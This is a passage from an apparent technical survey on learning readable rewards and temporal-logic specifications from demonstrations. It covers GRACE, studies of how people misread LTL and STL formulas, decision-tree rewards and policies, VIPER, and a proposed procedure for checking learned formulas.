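| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
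|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open a door identified by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Swap two balls between rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many levels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

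The results on the familiar levels are impressive for so few demonstrations. But BabyAI has been public since 2018, so its rules may have been in the language model's training data. Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels to guard against this. On two of them even the true reward hardly worked, so we can learn little about GRACE from them. On the third, GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because GAIL's reward model had to interpret images, while GRACE's code could read the type and colour of every object directly.

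MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which simple bodies learn to move. The scores below are average total rewards. AIRL is another adversarial method.

| Body | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 1902 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 790 | 1982 | 2108 |
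| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 3871 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 4772 | 6521 | 6512 |

GRACE did about as well as the adversarial methods with 200 demonstrations on the first two bodies, better on Ant, and worse on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model does poorly with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Finding a reward for each body took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

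They also tested GRACE in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, on three tasks in the Clock app. The rewards came from 8 to 12 recorded human demonstrations per task, with recordings from other apps as negative examples. The results are training curves averaged over the three tasks.

Only the MuJoCo experiments used the learner's own runs as negative examples. In BabyAI the negative examples came from a random agent, and Sapora and colleagues decided that the third phase was unnecessary. But they report that GRACE's rewards for the two-door level often did not depend on the order in which the doors were opened, and that its rewards for the ball-swapping level sometimes did not check where the balls ended up. The first error probably arose partly because GRACE used only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration as a positive example, and that state doesn't show which door opened first. Sapora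 and colleagues say that adding a suitable bad run, or all of the learner's runs, would easily fix such errors, but the main BabyAI experiments did not test this.

### Reading the code

GRACE's reward for setting a timer on the phone gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more as the agent types the correct digits, and 100 when all the digits match. A reader of the code can see that the agent gets the full reward without starting the timer, and can check whether the instruction allows that. The reader can also see, in a single line, that the target is set to one minute if the code finds no number in the instruction, a default that might go unnoticed for a long time in a neural network.

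The reward for Hopper is much less informative. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered features, with no explanation of what they measure. The comments beside the code, such as "expert states are typically negative", describe how the demonstrator's states differ from the learner's, which may have little to do with the purpose of the movement.

At least one comment is also wrong. It describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0, which are typical of the demonstrator. But the code adds twice the smaller of 0 and the feature, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2, and a later line subtracts another 0.5. A value of +1, typical of the learner, lowers it by only 2. The code therefore penalises the demonstrator's typical values slightly more than the learner's. A reader who trusts the comments without working through the arithmetic will conclude the opposite.

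Named features make such errors easier to catch. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) build reward programs from detectors with labels such as "ball rolls over obstacle", though they start from goals in ordinary language rather than from demonstrations.

### Who decides what a mistake is

| | What the loop revises | What counts as a mistake | Is the task reward given? | Main cost | Likely wrong result |
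|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li, 2017 | the reward weights | a policy that exceeds the risk limit | no | a model of the environment and a check in every round | a policy that runs into a hazard missing from the rule |
| Cho and colleagues | the formula and the policy | any collected run by the learner | yes | a formula search and constrained training in every round | a formula that is too strict |
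| Liu and colleagues | the formula and the policy | any run by the learner | no | a global search for each formula | a formula without a rule that the learner never broke |
| Sapora and colleagues | the reward program | states from random, unrelated or learner runs | no | thousands of language-model calls, plus training | code that separates the examples for the wrong reason |

Suppose the parcel robot's learner fetches the parcel, waits a moment and then goes to the door. In Zhou and Li's method, this run is harmless if the waiting breaks no safety rule. In the other three methods, it can become a negative example only because the learner produced it. The program may then add a rule against waiting, even if the demonstrator would not have minded.

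The opposite error occurs when the learner never makes an informative mistake. If every route it tries happens to avoid the wet floor, a short formula without *wet* separates its runs from the demonstrations just as well as a longer one that includes it. This is probably how the obstacle disappeared from Liu and colleagues' formula. More rounds of training help only if they lead the learner into the hazard missing from the formula.

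A person could reduce the first error by judging some of the learner's runs before the program counts them as mistakes, but none of these four methods includes this step. The person could judge only the runs on which two formulas disagree, which Roy and Huang's method already selects. For the parcel robot, one question about the run with the pause would be enough to decide whether waiting is allowed.

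## Checking whether people understand the specification

A person only has to look at one run to decide whether the robot may pause. Approving a whole formula is harder because it covers runs nobody has seen yet.

When researchers call a formula interpretable, they may mean that it has a precise meaning, that a person can restate it, or that a person can predict what behaviour it allows. The short parcel formula from the first section, F(parcel ∧ F door), has a precise meaning because a program can decide whether any run satisfies it. Most people could also learn to restate it as "fetch the parcel and reach the door afterwards". But someone who restates it correctly may not expect it to allow an earlier visit to the door. Anyone who has to approve a formula, or find the fault in one, needs to predict such cases.

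### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. They started the project after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The students among them had all taken classes that covered LTL, and the researchers had all encountered it before.

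| Group | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

People did much better at reading formulas than at writing them, which seems to favour methods that infer a formula and only ask a person to read it. But Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can translate "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what "until" requires. So they also showed people short runs and asked whether each one satisfied a formula.

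These questions revealed two common mistakes about "until". Some people, including about half of the 2021 students, thought that "red until green" holds even if green never comes on. Others thought that red has to go off when green comes on. Someone who makes the first mistake with the parcel formula would think that "stay away from the door until you have the parcel" accepts a robot that never fetches the parcel, as long as it never goes to the door.

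"Eventually" caused a subtler problem. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", fifteen students and two formal methods researchers (who work on mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) wrote a formula that means "at some point red is on, and it is never on again after that". They assumed that "eventually" picks out the first time red comes on, but the formula also allows the light to flash many times before it goes off for good. Anyone who makes the same assumption about F(parcel ∧ F door) will overlook the early visit to the door.

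### Judging everything a formula allows

A person who can classify one run correctly may still overlook an important one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could judge all the behaviour that a specification allows. Their 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and formal methods research groups.

Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a grid map for a game of capture the flag, along with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. The participant chose one of three answers:

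- valid, because every plan that meets the specification wins
- invalid, because some plan that meets the specification loses
- invalid, because no plan can meet the specification.

Some cases showed the specification as a raw formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. Participants first got an explanation of the notation and then answered practice questions with feedback. They earned more for each correct answer.

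Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved them all without reading them would have scored about 50%.

Participants were too willing to approve specifications. Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, approving a bad specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the approved specification allows harm.

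The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole explanation. Complexity had no significant effect either, although participants made slightly more errors with the more complex specifications. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about very short or very long ones. It only weakly supports the idea that favouring short formulas in a search makes the results easier to check.

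Participants familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar. These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to make a reviewer's confidence a good reason to trust the review.

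Siu and colleagues also surveyed papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic specifications were interpretable. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited research from the social sciences to support the claim, and none used that research in its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on people other than the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues made the specifications for the game, so participants did not have to judge a formula that a program had inferred from demonstrations or correct a learned reward. Participants also did not check a table of rewards or a neural network, and people might do even worse with those. The researchers decline to apply the 45% figure directly to real robots, whose users would know the task better and have more to lose from a mistake.

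### Showing one's work

The same laboratory then tried a teaching technique in which people drew example runs before answering (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*). The researchers also criticize six papers, including those by Chou and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, for claiming to learn interpretable policies without any evidence from human readers.

In the new game, a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The specifications used only "always" and "eventually", so "until" could not cause any errors. But they were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

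One group simply answered whether the specification was valid. The other two groups had to draw three winning runs that met the specification before calling it valid, or one losing run that met it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked that each run met the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
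| Draw runs, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Hurley and colleagues excluded four people who took part in a separate think-aloud test and eight who had given up, leaving 13 to 15 people per group, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 45%, because there were now two possible answers instead of three.

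The runs people drew help explain why drawing them didn't improve accuracy much. In the unchecked group, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Also, when a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn runs that met it. They had found winning runs, as the task asked, but missed the losing run that the specification also allowed.

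One participant had a better strategy. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, looked for a way it could do so under the specification, and then checked whether it could also fail to reach the goal in time.

A more recent study, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), is more encouraging about a different task. It reports that people without training in logic could use a system called ASQ-IT to write queries about an agent's behaviour, in a version of LTL for finite runs, and understand the results. Many of the wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the constraints on what happens between the start and the end of a run. The second mistake matters more for safety, because a rule such as "never cross the wet floor" is a constraint of this kind.

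### Auditing a learned formula

We can see how hard prediction is by checking a formula that a program really did learn. In the visiting-order task that Cho and colleagues gave ILCL, the true rule was F(red ∧ F(green ∧ F blue)), or "red, then green, then blue". Without the distances that define each region, the learned formula was

((F blue) U green) U red,

or "(eventually blue until green) until red". The paper describes the learned formulas as similar to the true ones, with some differences in syntax.

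Suppose the robot visits blue at step 3, green at step 4 and red at step 5, the reverse of the correct order. To check this run, we start with the innermost part of the formula and work outwards.

| Step | Robot is at | Is blue now or still to come? | Does "(eventually blue) until green" hold? | Is red now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | none of them | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | blue | yes | yes | no |
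| 4 | green | no | yes | no |
| 5 | red | no | no | yes |

From step 0 to step 3, the robot is either at blue or will reach it later, and at step 4 it reaches green. At that step, "until green" no longer requires anything about blue. The inner part therefore holds at every step before red, as the outer "until" requires, so the reversed run satisfies the learned formula. But it breaks the true rule, because the robot never visits green after red.

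A slightly slower robot would fail. If it visits blue at step 3, green at step 5 and red at step 7, then at step 4 it has left blue but not yet reached green, so the inner part is false. A reviewer who tried only this run would conclude that the formula enforces the right order.

The definition of "until" lets us work out which wrong runs the formula accepts, though the paper does not list them. If we ignore small differences in the regions' edges, the formula accepts every run in the correct order. A run in the wrong order can pass only if the robot starts on red, is on green one step before red, or is on blue one step before green.

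A six-step run that visits each colour exactly once, at different steps, has 120 possible timings. The true rule accepts 20 of them. The learned formula accepts those 20 plus 30 others, including 4 of the 20 that visit the colours in fully reversed order. In a run of 26 steps, about the length of the demonstrations, it accepts only 24 of the 2,600 fully reversed timings, less than 1%, so a reviewer who tests random reversed runs of this length will probably never see the fault.

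A robot trained on the formula can satisfy it and still break the true rule, as happened in the runs behind the 18.5% violation rate that Cho and colleagues found. Differences in the regions' edges can't explain all of these violations, because the learned distances are within 0.001 of the true ones, while the violating runs missed the true rule by about 0.19 on average (assuming that the paper gives violations in the same units as distances). The paper doesn't report how many of these runs were fully reversed.

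The paper prints the formula without brackets around "eventually blue", so a reader might take the inner part as "eventually (blue until green)". Any run that visits green satisfies that version, even if the robot never visits blue.

### A checking procedure

These results suggest that a program should find the awkward runs and a person should judge them. The check could go as follows.

1. Before showing the formula, ask the person to describe the task and sort a few runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. This records what they want before the formula can influence them.
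2. Have a program generate runs that the formula accepts and runs that it rejects. It should include near misses, for example by changing the order of two events, moving one event by a single step, leaving one out or starting the robot in each region.
3. Show the person some of these runs on a map, and mark which ones the formula accepts.
4. Show new runs without the answers. For each one, ask whether the formula accepts it and, separately, whether the robot should be allowed to do it.
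5. Mix in some formulas with known faults, such as a correct formula with one clause removed, and count how many the person approves.
6. Correct the formula or the explanation, then repeat the test with new runs.

The two questions in step 4 distinguish a misunderstanding of the formula from an error in the formula itself. If the person wrongly predicts whether the formula accepts a run, they have misunderstood it. If they correctly predict that it accepts the reversed run but say that the robot must not do this, the formula is wrong.

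Step 5 guards against people's tendency to approve formulas. If half of the formulas are faulty, someone who approves all of them gets half of the answers right but catches no faults. Researchers should therefore report scores on faulty and correct formulas separately.

Greenman and colleagues think they might have prevented some errors by asking people for one run that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to the specification, and asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a single one is. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating varied runs that satisfy an STL formula with very low robustness, because these may reveal cases that a reviewer would otherwise miss. If the search for a formula has left several candidates, runs that satisfy some but not others would also be useful.

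Some tools already help people check whether a specification says what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates examples for a formula so that its writer can compare them with what they meant and revise the formula. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous driving situations and found it helpful even though they already knew logic.

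Language models can now translate ordinary sentences into LTL, which makes checking more urgent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Such explanations may help people restate a formula, but a model that mistranslates a sentence may also explain the formula as if it were correct. The example runs in step 2 should therefore come from a program that evaluates the formula itself.

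None of these studies tested the whole procedure. Hurley and colleagues found that drawing runs took people much longer without clearly improving their answers, which is a reason for caution. Here, by contrast, the program supplies the difficult runs, but only an experiment can show whether this is enough.

The program also can't deliberately vary something that nobody has defined. Without a proposition for *wet*, it can't target runs that cross the wet floor. Such a run may still turn up by chance. A person could then notice the problem if the map shows the puddle, but not if the display lists only the propositions in the formula.

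## Measuring what interpretability costs in performance

A specification that people can check may still train a worse learner than an opaque reward, such as a neural network. It may also train a better one. Four effects contribute to the difference:

- The readable class may exclude the right reward, for example when the task needs an unlimited count and the class contains only finite state machines.
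- The restriction may help when demonstrations are few, because fewer wrong rewards happen to fit them.
- Searching for a formula and following its automaton take computation.
- A wrong specification misleads training. If the formula omits the wet floor, more training will not teach the robot to avoid it.

A single pair of success rates combines all four. For example, AL-STL used few demonstrations, but this is weak evidence that a small class helps, because AL-STL's formulas also supplied extra information.

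### How much a short list of candidates helps

Suppose a program has H candidate formulas, one of which is right, and a teacher labels randomly drawn runs as acceptable or unacceptable. A formula that misjudges more than a share ε of such runs will agree with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any candidate is this bad and still agrees with every label is therefore at most H · e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

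m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With δ = ε = 0.05, this gives 199 labelled runs for a thousand candidates and 337 for a million, an increase of only 138.

A neural network belongs to a much larger class. For a network with 320 weights, each stored in 32 bits, the same bound comes to about 142,000 runs. That many runs is sufficient but not necessary, and networks often learn from far fewer. The bound explains why a small class can help, but it does not predict by how much.

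The bound also doesn't apply directly to apprenticeship learning. Demonstrations are usually all acceptable runs, and the formula "always true" fits them however many there are. The list of candidate formulas may also lack the right one, in which case the program can only look for the candidate with the lowest error rate. Estimating every candidate's error rate to within ε then takes (ln 2H + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²) labelled runs, or about 2,120 for a thousand candidates.

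If a formula overlooks a narrow shortcut across the wet floor, random runs will seldom reveal the gap, but a learner looking for the fastest route will find the shortcut during training and take it every time.

### Decision trees as rewards

In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained readable and opaque rewards on the same data. They used pairs of runs, each labeled with the better run, rather than demonstrations.

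A decision tree asks a question at each branching point and ends at a leaf, which here holds a reward. In a differentiable tree, each branching point sends the state x to the left with probability

p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b)).

The program learns w and b, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharp the choice is. Because p changes smoothly, the tree can learn in the same way as a neural network. After training, the tree can give a soft or a hard reward. If a state has a 70% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 30% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, the soft reward is the weighted average, 0.7. The hard reward is the value of the more probable leaf, 1, and a person can trace it to a few decisions.

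Kalra and Brown used three kinds of task. In cart-pole, the true reward was 1 for every step with the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The tree had three branching points and four leaves, with 17 learned numbers in total, while the network had more than 300. Both learned from 2,000 pairs. In the grid worlds, each square showed a handwritten digit whose value was the reward. The tree had 3 branching points for the digits 0 to 3, and 15 for the digits 0 to 9. The third kind consisted of two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, in which the reward had to be computed from the pixels on the screen.

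They then trained policies on each reward and scored them on the true task.

| Task | Tree, hard reward | Tree, soft reward | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, out of 200 | 200.0 | 190.9 | 156.3 |
| Cart-pole, starting at the edge of the track | 7.7 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| Digits 0 to 3, % of the best return | 95.3 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Digits 0 to 9, % of the best return | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
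| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The Atari scores are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Each tree's score is from the better of two versions, which slightly favors the trees.

On the smaller tasks, using trees reduced performance little or not at all. The network's average in ordinary cart-pole was low largely because of three of the ten training runs, in which the learner seems to have forgotten what it had learned, so it does not show that trees are better. On the Atari games, the learner scored about a third as much with the hard reward as with the network in Breakout, and about a quarter as much in Beam Rider. The soft reward did better, but it blends all the leaves, so nobody can trace it to a few decisions. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard reward gives the learner too little guidance. They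 also found the tree with 15 branching points hard to interpret, even though it performed well.

A policy can score poorly even when the readable class contains the right reward, because training may not find it. For the digits 0 to 3, Kalra and Brown also tried leaves that choose from a list of exactly the four true rewards. Training didn't find the right values, and the policy scored 71.7%, compared with over 95% for a tree of the same shape with a different kind of leaf.

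### The same mistake in both rewards

When the cart started near the edge of the track, policies trained on either learned reward did badly, while one trained on the true reward scored 172.0. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart ran off the track, so the pairs contained little evidence about the cart's position. Kalra and Brown could see the effect in the tree, which branched mostly on the pole's angle. They call this "silent misalignment" because the policy does well in ordinary tests for the wrong reason.

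In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow when the player destroys an enemy ship and when the player loses a life. The tree gave a reward of 0 to the flash after a hit. Policies trained on the tree and on the network both moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

The readable reward was also wrong, but its faults were visible before anyone trained a policy on it. That helps only if someone notices them. Kalra and Brown knew the true rewards, but the studies in the previous section suggest that other readers would miss some faults.

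### Decision trees as policies

Other researchers make the policy readable instead of the reward. An influential early method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER first trains a neural network on the task. It then repeatedly lets the current decision tree act, records what the network would have done in each state, and fits a new tree to all the records so far. The fit gives more weight to states where, by the network's estimates, the worst action would lose a lot of reward.

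| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Half-cheetah lost about 4%, even with a tree that nobody could read in full. Giving more weight to the critical states kept the trees small; without that weighting, a perfect Pong tree needed 7,967 nodes.

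The trees were also much faster to check. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the measurements in a given Pong state could shift before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a comparable network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Extracting a readable policy takes computation, but it can reduce the computation needed for later checks.

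How readable a 769-node tree is depends on what a person wants to do with it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable because people cannot do the computation themselves. But each decision follows only one path through the tree, so working out a single action is much easier than reading the whole policy.

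Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use the time a computer needs for one decision as a stand-in for the effort of working out an action, and the size of the program in bytes as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain Python that does one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same values even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

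One of the programs drives the car in Mountain Car. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one for each action, and picks the action with the largest sum. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the sums are −0.53 for pushing left, −0.08 for not pushing and 0.60 for pushing right. At the same position and velocity −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27. The car therefore pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up its swing. The arithmetic is simple, but a reader has to try a few cases to see this strategy in the nine coefficients.

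Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 policies to imitate existing neural networks. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, decision trees whose tests combine several measurements, and small neural networks. On classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, the policies almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell well short on average. Small networks tended to score best on the control tasks, and trees on the Atari games, where the policies received a list of objects instead of pixels.

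No type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task, and a more readable policy sometimes performed better. Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. But in the temporal logic studies described in the previous section, a specification's complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, so bytes and seconds may be poor guides to how well people understand a formula.

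Neither VIPER nor these experiments test whether readability helps when demonstrations are few, because the trained network can supply as many examples as the program needs. Both also require training that network first.

### Describing a policy without replacing it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) leave the neural network in control and write a logic program that describes what it does. They record the agent's states and actions and translate each state into statements they defined by hand, such as "a shelf due for delivery is one cell to the north". They then search for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the recorded actions. In a simulated warehouse, one rule was to move forward if the agent was carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery was at most one cell to the north.

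They measure the match with an activation rate. For each action, this is

(times the agent took the action and the rules recommended it) / (times the agent took the action).

If the agent loads a shelf 100 times and the rules recommend loading on 60 of those occasions, the rate is 60%. In the warehouse, which had two agents and 32 shelves, the rate for the whole program rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% when training converged. On this measure, the rules still did not recommend most of the actions the agents took.

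The rate for loading rose considerably, while the rates for movements stayed almost constant. Veronese and colleagues explain that movements can replace one another (three left turns have the same effect as one right turn), whereas loading has a single clear purpose. When they tested the same rules in larger warehouses, the rates generally fell, though the rate for loading stayed fairly high.

The activation rate counts only the times the agent took the action, so a program that recommended every action in every state would score 100%. The search discourages such programs by treating actions the agent did not take as ones to exclude. But the published rates don't show how often the rules recommend something the agent would not do, or how many shelves the agents would deliver if they followed the rules.

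### Why the description and the policy can differ

A description can leave out anything its vocabulary doesn't cover, and it is least reliable in states the recorded runs never reached. Small errors also add up. If a description predicts each action correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts every action in a 100-step run only 37% of the time.

Ranking copies by their share of matching actions can even put the worse one first, as Bastani and colleagues prove with the example of a corridor. The best policy walks left and turns off at one square to collect a reward of T. A copy that always walks left matches this policy everywhere except at the turn, but collects no reward. A policy that always walks right differs from the best policy almost everywhere, but collects a reward that falls short of T by less than 1. VIPER therefore gives more weight to states where a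 mistake would lose more reward.

A perfect test score does not rule out a difference in performance between a tree and the original network. Bastani and colleagues' tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in 50 test games, but a logic solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, though it may have had other faults that nobody could find. Bastani and colleagues added one branching point to the tree and then proved that the new tree never loses.

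That proof applies only to the tree, so the network would have no guarantee if it kept playing. The logic programs in the warehouse have the same limitation because the network still chooses the actions. A reader can use the rules to guess how the agent behaves but has to test the guess on the agent itself.

### Adding the formula at run time

Another approach leaves the learned behaviour unrestricted and uses the formula only when the robot acts. Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*. Their robots learn short behaviours, such as opening a drawer, from demonstrations. A person then supplies an LTL formula that combines these behaviours in an order that may not appear in the demonstrations.

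This avoids training on every possible instruction. With four places to visit, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, ordered sequences of five visits. The method learns a policy that proposes several short sequences of actions and a predictor that estimates which propositions will be true the next time any of them changes. Neither receives the formula during training. The robot then repeats four steps.

1. Propose several short sequences of actions (32 in the navigation tests).
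2. Predict what each one will lead to.
3. Score each sequence by how close its likely outcomes bring the formula's automaton to acceptance. A state d transitions away from acceptance is worth γᵈ, and a state that can no longer reach acceptance is worth 0.
4. Carry out the sequence with the highest score, and update the automaton with what really happened.

For the parcel robot with γ = 0.9, *carrying* is worth 0.9, *done* is worth 1 and *failed* is worth 0. Before the robot has the parcel, one sequence has an 80% chance of leading to the shelf and a 20% chance of leading to the wet floor, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Another has a 10% chance of leading to the shelf and a 90% chance of leading to the door, so it scores 0.09. The robot chooses the first. After it picks up the parcel, the same calculation leads it to choose the door.

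In a simple navigation task, Zoellner and colleagues trained the method on 10,000 demonstrations, each going to a single coloured region. It then satisfied each of three complicated formulas in 50 out of 50 runs. DOPPLER, which gives the learner the formula during training, succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs. A baseline that used the same policy but ranked its proposals by robustness never succeeded.

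In CALVIN, a simulated kitchen-like table with a drawer, a sliding door and switches, the policy learned from six hours of human play. It averaged a 94.3% success rate across six combined instructions. Two competing methods planned sequences that always satisfied the instruction, for example by having the light go off, but the robot's actions usually failed to produce the planned result. A readable plan was therefore again a poor guide to what the robot did.

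Zoellner and colleagues also tested three safety rules that were not used to train the learned parts, such as keeping the gripper open. Adding an optional step that adjusts the chosen actions to increase robustness raised the share of runs that finished the task and obeyed the rule from 14% to 92.7%. On a real robot arm, with 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers and pouring from it, the method completed a repeating task in all five trials.

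The formula plays no part in training, so if someone finds an error in it, they can correct it without retraining. A person must still define the propositions. The method looks only one change ahead, so it cannot guarantee that the robot will satisfy the formula. It also estimates each proposition separately, which can cause errors when a formula depends on a particular combination. The motor behaviour remains opaque, and anything the formula does not specify, such as how hard the gripper squeezes, comes from the demonstrations.

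### A test that separates the effects

None of these experiments measures all four effects for rewards learned from demonstrations. A suitable test would compare a readable reward with an opaque one while keeping everything else the same.

The readable reward and the neural network reward should be learned from the same demonstrations and side information. If the readable reward can use the propositions *parcel*, *door* and *wet*, the neural network should receive them too, along with a memory of earlier steps. If a person supplies a formula, the network should receive its automaton state or robustness as an extra input, which it can use or ignore. Testing one learner with only the formula and another with only the demonstrations would show how much each contributes.

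The training budget should include both the search for the formula and the learner's practice. For methods such as ILCL and GRACE, counting only environment steps would leave out much of the computation.

| Effect | What to vary | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The class excludes the right reward | tasks whose true rule is inside or outside the class | a gap that remains with plentiful demonstrations, only on tasks outside the class |
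| The restriction helps with little data | the number of demonstrations, such as 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 | an advantage for the readable reward that shrinks as the number grows |
| Search and automata add computation | the length of the formula | total computing time needed to reach the same violation rate |
| A wrong specification misleads training | the correct formula or one with a deliberate error | extra violations of the true rule |

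Comparing readable and opaque rewards requires testing several demonstration counts, because the count may change which reward performs better. Suppose the readable reward leads to violations in 10% of runs with either 5 or 500 demonstrations, while the opaque reward leads to violations in 40% of runs with 5 and 2% with 500. A study using only 5 demonstrations would find that the readable reward leads to fewer violations, while a study using only 500 would find the opposite.

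The score should include the return and the share of runs that break the true rule, which the learners never see. A robot that crosses the wet floor may earn a high return because it arrives early. The tests should also include changed environments, such as a puddle in a new place, because the faulty rewards in cart-pole looked fine until the cart started near the edge.

A study needs about 430 independent runs for each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Many experiments so far have used 50 or 100. The runs should come from several separately trained policies, because hundreds of runs of one policy show little about how the next training attempt will turn out.

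For the deliberate error, the researchers could remove the clause about the wet floor, reverse the order of the parcel and the door, or add a harmless habit such as always waiting at the shelf. The opaque learner should receive the same faulty formula as an input, since it might learn from the demonstrations to ignore the formula. People who don't know about the error should review the readable reward before training starts. If they notice that the wet floor clause is missing, the researchers can correct the formula, train again and count how many violations the review prevented.
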